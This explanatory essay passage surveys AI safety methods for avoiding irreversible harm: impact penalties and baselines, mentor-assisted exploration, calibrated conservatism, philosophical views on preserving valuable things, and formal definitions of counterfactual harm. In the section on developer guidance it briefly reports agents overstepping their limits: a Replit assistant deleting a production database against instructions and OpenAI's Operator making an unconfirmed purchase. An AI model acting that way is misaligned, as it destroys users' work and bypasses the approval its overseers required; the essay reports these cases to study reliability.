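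### When waiting does the damage

In the forest example, waiting costs some income but leaves every option open. For a doctor, waiting can do permanent harm. Suppose a patient has an even chance of having a fast-moving infection. An operation would reduce the patient's health by 10 units, whether or not the infection is there. A test result will arrive tomorrow, but if the infection is real, a day's delay will permanently reduce the patient's health by a further 30. Waiting therefore leads to a loss of 40 half the time and none otherwise, which averages 20. Operating now leads to a loss of only 10, so the doctor should operate without the result.

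Both choices here are irreversible, so a rule against irreversible steps doesn't help the doctor. A penalty measured against a baseline of doing nothing would even favour the worse choice, because it would count the operation as a change the agent made but treat the lost health as part of the baseline.

### Preparing for a goal that arrives later

The forest owner is in much the same position as the agent that Turner and colleagues studied in 2022, which learns its true goal only after it has started work. In the second period, a standing forest is worth 25 on average and a developed one 10. That difference of 15 is more than the 10 that building would earn at once.

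Turner and colleagues also write the reward that this agent should maximise, average reward plus weighted attainable utility, in a form that looks very like an impact penalty:

$$\bar r(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_R(s_i^{\varnothing}) - V_R(s_i)\right].$$

The only new term is $V_R(s_i^{\varnothing})$, the attainable utility in the inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in after $i$ steps of a default policy. The agent cannot change this value, so subtracting it lowers every plan's score equally, and the ranking of plans would be the same under any other default policy. The baseline matters in attainable utility preservation (AUP) because that method takes absolute differences. Preparing for an unknown goal is therefore a reason to value options, but not a basis for choosing a baseline. Turner and colleagues call that choice "more of an art than a science", and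 they did not derive AUP or any other existing penalty as a solution to their problem.

Turner and colleagues tested whether AUP helps an agent whose goal changes. In two of the small grid worlds from the earlier experiments, they let an agent work for 10 steps and then gave it a new, randomly drawn goal, repeating the draw 1,000 times. In Options, where the agent can get a crate stuck in a corner, the AUP agent did better than an ordinary agent for 78 per cent of the goals. In Damage, where the agent can bump into a person, it did better for only 49 per cent, and they couldn't explain the difference. One reason may be that a random goal seldom depends on whether somebody got bumped, whereas a stuck crate permanently rules out many arrangements.

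### Why trial and error fails

In the cases so far, the agent has received new information without having to act. Most learning agents have to find things out by trying actions, some of which can only be tried once.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) showed how serious this is. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as possible from whatever situation it has reached. This is a low standard, because even an agent stuck in a trap can meet it by making the best of the trap. The paper considers agents that are certain to meet this standard in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning a course of action that brings close to the maximum reward forever.

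They proved that, with probability 1, such an agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to be destroyed. Suppose the agent has tried some risky plan a hundred times and then gives it up for good. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but the 101st attempt there leads to heaven. An agent that has to do well in every environment can't ignore this one, so it has to keep trying the plan forever. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7 per cent, and further attempts push that chance towards zero.

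The theorem covers any event, not just the agent's own destruction. If the event is the breaking of a particular vase, the agent eventually breaks it or runs out of chances to do so, and the same is true of destroying anything else valuable within its reach.

An agent can avoid a mistake it cannot repair by giving up some possible gains. One researcher wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough up would let him fly. He never tested it, although he realised he might be missing out on something enormous. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its world, may likewise decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

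But an agent that stops exploring may never learn to do anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the dilemma with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without information from another source.

### Asking someone who knows

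Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. It hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The proof does not show how long that takes.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) calculates how much help an agent needs. At each step the agent faces a situation $x$, and each action has some probability $\mu$ of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent never observes these probabilities, and its only feedback comes from asking a mentor, whose policy is $\pi^m$, what to do. The product of the chosen actions' probabilities over all $T$ steps is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its regret is how far that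 chance falls short of the mentor's.

The agent also has to be able to apply advice about one situation to a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation:

$$\left|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

Using the mentor's advice for $x'$ in situation $x$ adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. For example, the right response to a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also right for a 3.1 mm spot.

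Even this isn't enough in general. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would never cause one. Suppose the possible situations fall into 10,000 groups, and the right action in one group reveals nothing about the right action in the others. An agent that asks only a few hundred questions has to guess in nearly all of the groups. With $L = 1$, each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If the agent takes a million steps and guesses wrong on half of them, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 4 in a million.

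The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known family that is simple enough to learn when mistakes aren't permanent. If the family is simple only in a weaker sense, the situations the agent faces must also not be too concentrated in any one place. The agent follows the policy it has learned so far, but asks the mentor whenever it intends an action that the mentor has never recommended in a similar situation. Over a long enough run, both its regret and the share of steps on which it asks fall towards zero.

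In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that also have to earn reward. They compare the agent's whole history with the one the mentor would have had from the same start, so a disaster counts against the agent even if it acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent's average reward per step still approaches the mentor's.

The guarantees become much weaker as situations become more complicated. The table shows the main term of each bound for a million steps, with constants set to 1 and logarithms left out, so the figures are rough. A "feature" is one of the numbers that describe a situation.

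| Features | Lost chance of avoiding catastrophe (2024) | Steps with a question (2024) | Steps with a question (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 14% | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | 53% |

An office or a kitchen has far more than ten features that matter. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which is an open problem. They suggest that giving the agent a set of examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

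*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes the agent pessimistic instead of having it measure similarity. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward could be as low as $-L$. Suppose $L$ is 100 and the agent reliably earns 0.9. If it thinks a new scheme would most likely earn 1 but has a 0.2 per cent chance of earning −100, the scheme's expected reward is about 0.8, so the agent declines. A mentor takes over whenever the agent expects less than −1 from its best plan.

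Mentors also take over at random, so the agent can learn from them. At step $t$ the chance of a handover is $t^{-1/3}$, and each handover lasts longer than the ones before. With a discount factor of 0.9, mentors would still be in control about a fifth of the time after a million steps, and about 3 per cent of the time after a billion. In return, the agent eventually performs at least as well as its best mentor at almost every step.

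Ebtekar and Cohen also proved that the agent's own planning will not cause any event that a short program could recognise unless a mentor has caused it first. This protects well against an unprecedented disaster, but it protects particular valued things much less, because once a mentor has broken one vase, breaking a vase is no longer unprecedented.

All these results compare the agent with what a human mentor would have done. An agent that matches its mentor will destroy whatever the mentor would have destroyed.

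### When nobody is there to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) removed the mentor and let the agent abstain instead. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The possible loss grows with the distance from familiar situations.

If every situation is far from any familiar one, the agent can't do well. Suppose there are 100 steps, and each time the agent acts it either always earns 1 or always loses 99. An agent that never acts might miss out on 100, but one that acts even once to find out might lose 99. When some situations are familiar, Liaw and Plaut's agent acts only within a trusted region around them and stops wherever the evidence shows that acting is harmful. Its average shortfall per step then falls towards zero.

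All of this depends on abstaining being safe, which it is when an agent is tidying files but not when it is treating the patient with the infection.

### What developers tell their agents

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to be especially careful about potentially destructive actions when working autonomously, because mistakes can spread further in that setting. Anthropic writes that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. Because waiting for people can take a lot of time, it also asks Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as making its choices clear and reversible and carrying on with other work in the meantime.

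OpenAI's Model Spec requires agents to work within an agreed scope, which covers the side effects the user will accept and when the agent must stop for approval. Agents should control side effects the user may not want, particularly irreversible ones, and be open about those that occur. Both companies therefore compare an action with what the user has authorised or would authorise, not with a world in which the agent did nothing. This avoids many of the problems with inaction baselines but relies on the model's judgement about what people would approve.

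Written rules don't guarantee that an agent will ask before acting. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and how OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

Asking too often also wastes people's time. If an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and each question takes five minutes of somebody's attention, asking every time would use more than two working days. Suppose a wrong deletion would destroy 1,000 minutes of work and the person would always catch it. Asking then saves time on average only if the chance of a mistake is above 0.5 per cent. An agent that estimates the chance at 0.1 per cent when it is really 2 per cent will skip the question, which saves five minutes but loses 20 on average.

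An agent therefore has to know how likely it is to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by checking whether an agent succeeds at 80 per cent of the tasks it is 80 per cent confident about, and whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. They tested 15 models and found that overall reliability, which includes these two measures, had improved much less than accuracy.

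People who approve an agent's actions also provide weaker protection than the mentors in the theorems, who choose the actions themselves. Cohen and colleagues point out that some dangerous series of actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that a person may never take them, yet that person may not recognise the danger when an agent proposes them.

Asking the user for approval often takes less of their time if the agent prepares the irreversible step without taking it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* pairs each risky action with a less committing one that serves the same purpose. For example, the agent saves an email as a draft instead of sending it, or prepares a payment for approval instead of paying. The user can then review twenty drafts at once. This helps little with urgent work, because a message left in drafts overnight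 may be useless by morning.

### Adjusting the penalty automatically

A designer can also let experience determine how cautious the agent should be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the fixed strength of an impact penalty with one that changes after every action:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the current strength, $\ell_t$ is the harm the last action did, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the average harm the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. With $\alpha$ and $\eta$ both at 0.1, an action with a harm of 1 raises the strength by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so nine harmless actions cancel one harmful one.

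The researchers tested the rule on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played one game ten times, for 100 steps each, while five copies of a smaller model scored its options. The baseline at each step was the available action with the fewest ethical violations, so only avoidable violations counted as harm.

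| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15 per cent, the agent committed about 40 per cent fewer violations than with no penalty and earned about as much reward. The stricter targets reduced its reward, although rewards varied a lot from run to run.

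This rule suits harms that are frequent and individually bearable, such as small lies in a game. Its strength rises only after something has gone wrong, and its target is an average over many actions. If an agent deletes the only copy of a manuscript, the rule makes it more careful with later manuscripts, but the first is still lost. The researchers accept that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

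## Is there reason to keep a valuable thing when a better one could replace it?

A forest's owner has reason to leave it standing while there is more to learn about it, but that reason disappears once there is nothing left to learn. Suppose everyone agrees that a museum could make a slightly better statue, but only by melting down the one it has. If the museum should aim for as much value as possible, it should melt the old statue. Many people would hesitate, and philosophers disagree about whether they would be right to.

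In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen was a socialist and stayed firmly opposed to the British Conservative Party. According to Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to a posthumous collection of Cohen's work, the essay began as a response to a proposal that All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, accept outside funding.

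### Valuing a thing and valuing its value

Cohen thought it a mistake to treat a statue like a ten-pound note, which people will swap for any other because they care only about what it can buy. Someone who happily melts down a statue to make a slightly better one treats it as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", when they should care about the statue itself. Even if the new statue is equally good or a little better, the owner has reason to regret losing the old one.

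Cohen described two ways of valuing a thing other than for the amount or type of value it has. Particular valuing means valuing something as the particular valuable thing it is, as a visitor might value a great painting. Personal valuing means valuing something because of its special relation to oneself, as someone might value a vase from their grandmother. A stranger has no personal reason to keep that vase, but may have a reason based on particular valuing if it is a fine one. Cohen also argued, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to their wishes.

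The reason to keep a thing can be outweighed. Ralf Bader, reviewing Cohen's posthumous collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* (2013), calls the bias "non-absolute", and Cohen declined to say how strong it should be. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes an early draft in which Cohen asks readers not to expect an answer. Suppose the old statue is worth 100 on some scale and the museum gives the reason to keep it a weight of 5. The museum would then refuse a replacement worth 103 but accept one worth 110, with some regret.

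### The Reversal Test

People often prefer what they already have for no good reason. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had very reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2 per cent chose the combination they already had and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's. In the second group, 58.3 per cent chose the combination they already had and 5.8 per cent chose the first group's.

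Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. When people think that raising some quantity would make things worse, they can be asked whether lowering it would make things better. If they reject both changes, they need to explain why the present amount is better than the amounts on either side. Most quantities could take many values and only a few of those can be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

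Their main example is a safe, affordable treatment that raises human intelligence. Most people who think its consequences would be bad would also oppose lowering intelligence. Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to defend the present level:

- Evolution may already have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. But people now live very differently from their distant ancestors, and evolution favours reproduction, not happiness.
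- Changing may cost more than it gains, which could justify the United States in keeping its customary units instead of going metric. For intelligence, Bostrom and Ord reply that costs such as rewriting school curricula would arise once, while the benefits would be permanent.
- The change may have unknown bad effects. It may also have unknown good ones, and more intelligent people might be better at preventing disasters such as pandemics.
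- Perhaps morality requires us to benefit only people who will exist anyway, so there is no reason to create cleverer people. But people alive now could take the treatment themselves, and they might also benefit from a cleverer younger generation.

The Double Reversal Test is meant to deal with all four defences at once. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. People take a permanent treatment that raises their intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so their intelligence will rise above the old level. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. The higher level must therefore be acceptable even after allowing for the costs and risks of getting there, which suggests that taking the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

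The tests don't always favour change. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might not bring any benefit that would justify redesigning clothes and buildings. In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen defends the bias, suggesting that such inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. That may be a reason to trust the bias when the effects of a change are uncertain, but it doesn't give the museum a reason to keep the old statue, because the museum already knows that the new one would be better.

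### Nebel's defence of the status quo

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, suspected that Cohen's view is a case of status quo bias. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, agrees that Cohen's view supports the bias but argues that the bias is sometimes rational. The museum can pass the Reversal Test by pointing out that replacing the statue would destroy it, whether the new one is better or worse. The museum doesn't have to believe that no statue could be more beautiful.

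Nebel gives the example of Job, whose children die in a test of his faith and who later has ten more. However good the new children are, Job has reason to wish he had kept the first ones. By contrast, if a genie offered to switch Britain to driving on the right at no cost, many people would not count the fact that the British now drive on the left as a reason to refuse. The difference seems to be that children, unlike a traffic rule, are valuable in themselves.

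In the case of human intelligence, Nebel claims only a "partial" rescue. Raising or lowering intelligence might damage existing ways of life, which is a reason against doing either, but the benefits of greater intelligence may matter more. The poisoned water story suggests that this reason is weak, since the people in it also have a way of life to lose, yet hardly anyone thinks they should poison themselves to keep it. A conservative could reply that adding poison is an act and letting intelligence rise is not. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether that distinction matters because they consider only consequences.

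The double test is much harder to apply to a statue. Intelligence can fall and rise again, but putting out a fire doesn't bring back a statue it has melted. The tests are therefore stronger against a preference for the present amount of something than against a preference for a particular thing.

A conservative may seem to contradict themselves by preferring statue $x$ to statue $y$ when they own $x$, and $y$ to $x$ when they own $y$. Nebel replies that these are two preferences with different reference points, which one can write as

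$$x \succ_x y \quad\text{and}\quad y \succ_y x.$$

Nobody holds both at the same time, so there is no contradiction, but the outcome now depends on the order of events. Suppose the museum's statue is worth 100, its reason to keep whatever it has still counts for 5, and it is offered statues worth 104, 108 and 112, in that order. It refuses the first because the gain is only 4, accepts the second because the gain is 8, and refuses the third because the gain is again 4. If the offer of 112 had come first, the museum would have ended up with the best statue.

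Nebel also gives a tentative reason to use the status quo as a baseline. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" may not be transitive, so that $A$ can be better than $B$ and $B$ better than $C$ without $A$ being better than $C$. If so, the options may have no overall ranking, but people could still compare each one with the status quo. For example, a committee filling a vacancy could choose the applicant who would most improve on having nobody in the job.

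### Why should existing things have a special claim?

Cohen's distinction doesn't establish that people should favour what already exists. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines someone who loses a dress of Princess Diana's but gains another of hers that is equally valuable. The owner may care about each dress for its own sake and still have no special reason for regret. Cohen's principle also seems too broad. Nobody has reason to make a sandcastle last forever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one could replace it.

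Samuel Scheffler instead bases the reason to keep a valuable thing on people's attitudes. He argues that valuing something partly means seeing reasons to preserve it, and that people can value only what they know. They can't value a replacement that doesn't exist yet, so they favour what they have. Nebel objects that this leaves out valuable things nobody knows about, such as wilderness no human has visited.

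Nebel proposes that some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and that people should preserve them when survival is good for them. Bulldozing an ecosystem, for example, is bad for the ecosystem. But many philosophers believe that coming into existence can't be better for a thing than never existing, so a possible replacement has no comparable claim to be created. This argument works well for people but is harder to accept for a statue, because it requires that things can go well or badly for a lump of bronze. Nebel allows that there is room for disagreement about this.

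Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, finds a simpler basis in psychology. People become attached to the things that make up their lives, and losing them hurts. Quigley doesn't think this alone justifies the attachment, since people might do better to overcome it, and draws the justification from Cohen's idea of accepting the given. Someone who is always ready to leave their spouse for a slightly better one will probably be less happy than someone who is content. This view also gives people a reason to keep a worn-out chair they are attached to, even if it has no particular value, and it makes the reason to keep things more like the reason not to hurt people. But it gives little protection to anything nobody is attached to.

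Quigley discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher O'Brien that is meant to exclude all such attachments. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed and is destroyed at a certain moment, and in the other, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. Anyone who prefers the second history seems to think destruction is bad in itself. Quigley accepts that some people have this intuition but doubts that something so abstract can explain why nearly everyone is reluctant to replace what they have.

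### Which moment's goods count?

A rule that protects existing things must specify when a thing has to exist to be protected. If it protects only what exists today, it permits a plan to destroy a valuable thing as soon as someone makes it next year. O'Brien's version avoids this by also protecting things that will come to exist whatever anyone does. Nebel likewise reads Cohen as favouring what is actual, which includes what will exist as well as what exists now.

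Cohen's principle is harder to apply to valuable things that have already been replaced. Nebel imagines that All Souls admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label, and that somebody can reverse all this the next day. A conservative would surely want the old college back. But the old college no longer exists, so Cohen's principle protects the new one if it has any value in itself. Quigley notes that Cohen accepted this consequence but considered it a shortcoming. Quigley adds that the example is too easy, because the rock label is presumably a worse college. It is harder to decide whether to restore the original when its successor is just as good.

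| View | A good thing made yesterday | A lost original that could replace an equally good successor |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Has a full claim at once | Has no claim, so keep the successor |
| Scheffler | Has little claim until people come to value it | Has a claim while people still value it |
| Nebel | Has a claim at once if it is worth caring about for its own sake | May have a claim, but so may the successor |
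| Quigley | Has little claim until people grow attached to it | Has a claim that fades with time |

Cohen's answer, like a stepwise inaction baseline, favours whoever acts first. Once a developer has replaced an old market hall with an equally good one, there is more reason to keep the new hall than to restore the old one. A starting-state baseline would favour restoring the old hall, however long ago the developer pulled it down and however fond people had become of the new one. Quigley's view falls between these and seems closest to how people feel, but applying it requires knowing who is attached to what.

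Goods that people obtained unjustly raise a further problem. Cohen's example was ancient Egypt, which had both slavery and the pyramids. Nebel replies that injustice has negative value, so there is no conservative reason to preserve it, and that ending injustice usually matters more than preserving valuable things. Often it is possible to do both, since freeing the slaves doesn't destroy the finished pyramids and returning a looted statue doesn't destroy the statue. But if an agent's baseline includes who holds the statue, returning it would be a change from that baseline, and the agent might be reluctant to do so.

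Being attached to something doesn't reliably show that there is reason to keep it. A slave owner may be very attached to a way of life that depends on slaves. People may even become attached to their own subjection, but Nebel says they still have reason to want to be free, whatever they have come to prefer.

### A perfect copy

Suppose a household robot smashes a treasured vase and replaces it with a perfect copy. On Cohen's view, the owner has lost something even if the copy is equally beautiful. But if the robot's description of the world includes only whether a vase of that kind is on the table, the state after the replacement is the same as the state before. The robot can reach the same states as before, so relative reachability measures no loss. Attainable utility preservation also measures no lasting change, because any goal defined on those states is as attainable as before. At most,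 the robot incurs a small penalty for the time when the table was empty. Adding goals or changing the weights doesn't help, since every comparison is between a state and itself.

The designer can fix this by recording whether the vase is the original. There are then three states: the original on the table, a copy on the table, or no vase. If the robot can always buy a copy, it can reach all three while the original is intact but only two after smashing it. Without discounting, the loss is one third, and buying a copy doesn't reduce it.

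With this description, relative reachability behaves somewhat as Cohen recommends. If the replacement is a better vase instead of a copy, the loss is still one third, because new options don't cancel it. With a penalty strength of 15, the robot loses 5 points, so it replaces the original only if the better vase brings more than 5 points in extra reward. The museum used the same threshold for its statue.

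But the designer can't record the history of everything. If the state includes how many times each cup has been used, making tea permanently rules out every state in which the cup has had fewer uses, and almost every action becomes irreversible again. An option-based measure can protect the vase once the designer has recorded its history, but it doesn't determine which histories are worth recording.

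The designer also has to decide what kind of history to record. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that people who want to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as a source of value. On that account, the copy of the vase is worth less than the original, so no bias towards existing things is needed. The two views differ when the replacement has an equally good history, as with Princess Diana's two dresses. Swapping one for the other counts as a loss only if the state identifies each dress separately, rather than recording just that it was hers. Cohen's view requires that the swap be a loss, but Nebel doubts that it is.

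## When does making a change count as doing harm?

An AI could preserve every valuable object and still leave people worse off. "Worse off" implies a comparison, and philosophers have mainly used three. On the temporal account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they were before. On the counterfactual account, it harms them if they would have been better off without it. On an entitlement account, it harms them if it leaves them with less than somebody owed them. The temporal account resembles a starting-state baseline, and the counterfactual account resembles an inaction baseline. An entitlement account needs a baseline defined by rights and duties.

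The counterfactual account of harm is the most popular. As Hanna states it in *Harm* (2015), an event is harmful overall for a person if they are better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't happen. Ben Bradley's *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) argues that two kinds of case are very serious problems for this account. In one, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. In the other, Batman decides to keep a set of golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harms him by keeping his own property.

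It is also hard to say whether a change harms people who would not have existed without it, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. Suppose a couple conceive a child while one of them is taking a drug that will give the child a painful illness. If they had waited a month, they would have had a healthy child, but a different one. The sick child has a life worth living, so it can't complain that it would have been better off if they had waited.

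| Case | Temporal account | Counterfactual account | Entitlement account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief robs Bob just before another thief would have | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| Batman keeps his golf clubs | No harm | Harm | No harm, unless he owed them to Robin |
| A couple conceive a sick child instead of waiting | No earlier state to compare | No harm | Depends on whether they can owe a child health it could never have had |

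The entitlement account gives the most natural answers here, but partly because people applying it have already decided who did wrong. If theft is wrong because it harms the owner, it is circular to add that it harms the owner because it is wrong. The account also overlooks accidental harm. A patient who has a rare allergic reaction to the right medicine has received everything the doctor owed them, yet the medicine has harmed them.

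The temporal account misses harms that leave people no worse off than before, as when a nurse hides a patient's medicine and the patient stays just as ill. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh keeps the temporal account for losses of well-being and adds that ill-being is a harm in itself, without any comparison. That covers both the patient's illness and the child's. Gardner (2014) rejects a purely non-comparative account but still thinks that harm can explain what is wrong in cases like the child's. One way is to compare the child's life to the same life without the illness, rather than to never having existed. In *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating* (2012), Bradley argues that bringing someone into existence can harm them.

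Bradley concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that moral theorists should stop relying on it. Defenders of the counterfactual account can reply that the heart attack and the cannonball together harmed Batman, since he would be alive if neither had happened. That is true, but it doesn't identify the heart attack as what harmed him, and it would let an AI that robbed Bob share the blame with a thief who never touched him. Defenders can also accept that keeping the clubs harms Robin and add that such harms are usually permissible, but then the fact that an act is harmful no longer means it needs a special excuse. Holtug (2002) found that if any negative effect on a person can be a harm, the principle that society may restrict liberty only to prevent harm does too little to protect liberty. Building moral judgements into the concept of harm didn't produce a plausible principle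 either.

Philosophers still disagree about what harm is. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg doubt both the counterfactual account and its main rival, on which harming someone means causing them to be in a bad state. Alastair Norcross argues that whether an act harms depends on which alternative the speakers are comparing it with, and *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the counterfactual account against this argument. Whoever is right, a designer who wants to put harm into an equation has to specify the alternative.

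### Comparing with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, have the designer choose a default action $\bar a$. If an agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ U(\bar a, x, Y_{\bar a}) - U(a,x,y)\right) \mid a,x,y\right].$$

Here $U$ is the affected person's utility, and $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that person would have had under the default action. As in relative reachability, taking the maximum stops gains from cancelling losses.

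In the main example, half of patients with a disease survive untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive, but half of those killed by treatment 2 would have survived untreated. The last column below uses the same model with treatment 2 as the default.

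| Action | Survival | Harm compared with no treatment | Harm compared with treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.10 | 0 |

Suppose a hospital's guidelines recommend treatment 2, and the designer makes it the default against which harm is measured. Treatment 2 then counts as harmless by definition, even though it kills people, and the gentler treatment looks harmful. Richens and colleagues reply that any action is harmless compared with itself, and that calling an action the default doesn't endorse it. To assess the treatment's own dangers, they would compare it with no treatment. This is reasonable, but they offer no general method for choosing the default.

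An agent can apply the definition by maximising $U - \lambda h$, which penalises people's losses instead of changes to the world. Richens and colleagues tried this on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data. Setting $\lambda$ to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. They also found that lowering the dose could cut harm by 90 per cent while reducing the drug's effect by only 2 per cent.

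The definition requires an extra choice when an action stops someone else from harming the same person. Suppose Alice steals \$1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing \$2. Compared with doing nothing, Alice has left Bob a dollar better off. To count her theft as a harm, the designer can hold Eve's behaviour fixed, so that Eve steals nothing in either case. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots Bob to give him a painless death. The two stories have the same causal structure, but Richens and colleagues want to count Alice's effect on Eve's behaviour in the second, so that Alice doesn't count as harming Bob overall. The designer therefore has to make a moral judgement before measuring the harm.

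### Comparing with a default level of utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility $d$ instead of a default action. An act harms someone if

1. the outcome gives them a utility below $d$, and
2. the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have left them even worse off.

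To test what caused an outcome, Beckers and colleagues change the act while holding chosen facts as they actually were. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Whether Batman harms Robin by not giving him golf clubs depends on $d$. If Robin has no reason to expect clubs, $d$ is his utility without them, and Batman doesn't harm him. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, $d$ is higher and Batman does harm him.

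In one example, a self-driving car can't stop before it hits a stationary car, so it steers into a fence and injures its passenger, Bob. His utility is 0.5, compared with 0 if the car had hit the stationary car and 1 if he had escaped unhurt. If $d$ is 1, the car harms Bob, but not strictly, because doing nothing would have been worse. If it could have alerted Bob in time for him to steer clear, the harm is strict. If the designer sets $d$ at 0.5, the car does no harm, even if it could have alerted him in time.

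Richens and colleagues argue that sometimes no sensible level for $d$ works. To adapt one of their examples, suppose Bob has \$1,000, Alice steals \$100 and a colleague then gives him \$100. If $d$ is the value of his original \$1,000, Bob doesn't end up below it, so by this measure the theft did no harm. To count the theft as harm, the designer has to set $d$ higher than the value of anything Bob ever had.

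In another example, Eve robs Bob, but she wouldn't have dared if Alice had given him a golf club. Eve counts as harming Bob only if the default level $d$ is above his utility after the robbery. But then Alice also counts as harming him, merely because she kept her clubs. A default action handles this case better, since the designer can specify that Alice keeps her clubs by default. A default level works better when someone follows the rules and causes an accident, because it can count the usual action as harmful.

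### Counting victims or comparing averages

The default is easier to choose for a narrow job. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers a system that gives a human expert a shortlist of possible answers. The default is that the expert decides alone, so the system can do harm only when the expert would have been right without it. The designer sets a limit on the average harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions at each time step and measures the share of people in the same state who would do worse under the action that is better on average.

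An agent may also be wrong about the comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines expected harm using the agent's own model of the world, so an agent with an inaccurate model could expect an action to be harmless when it does a great deal of harm.

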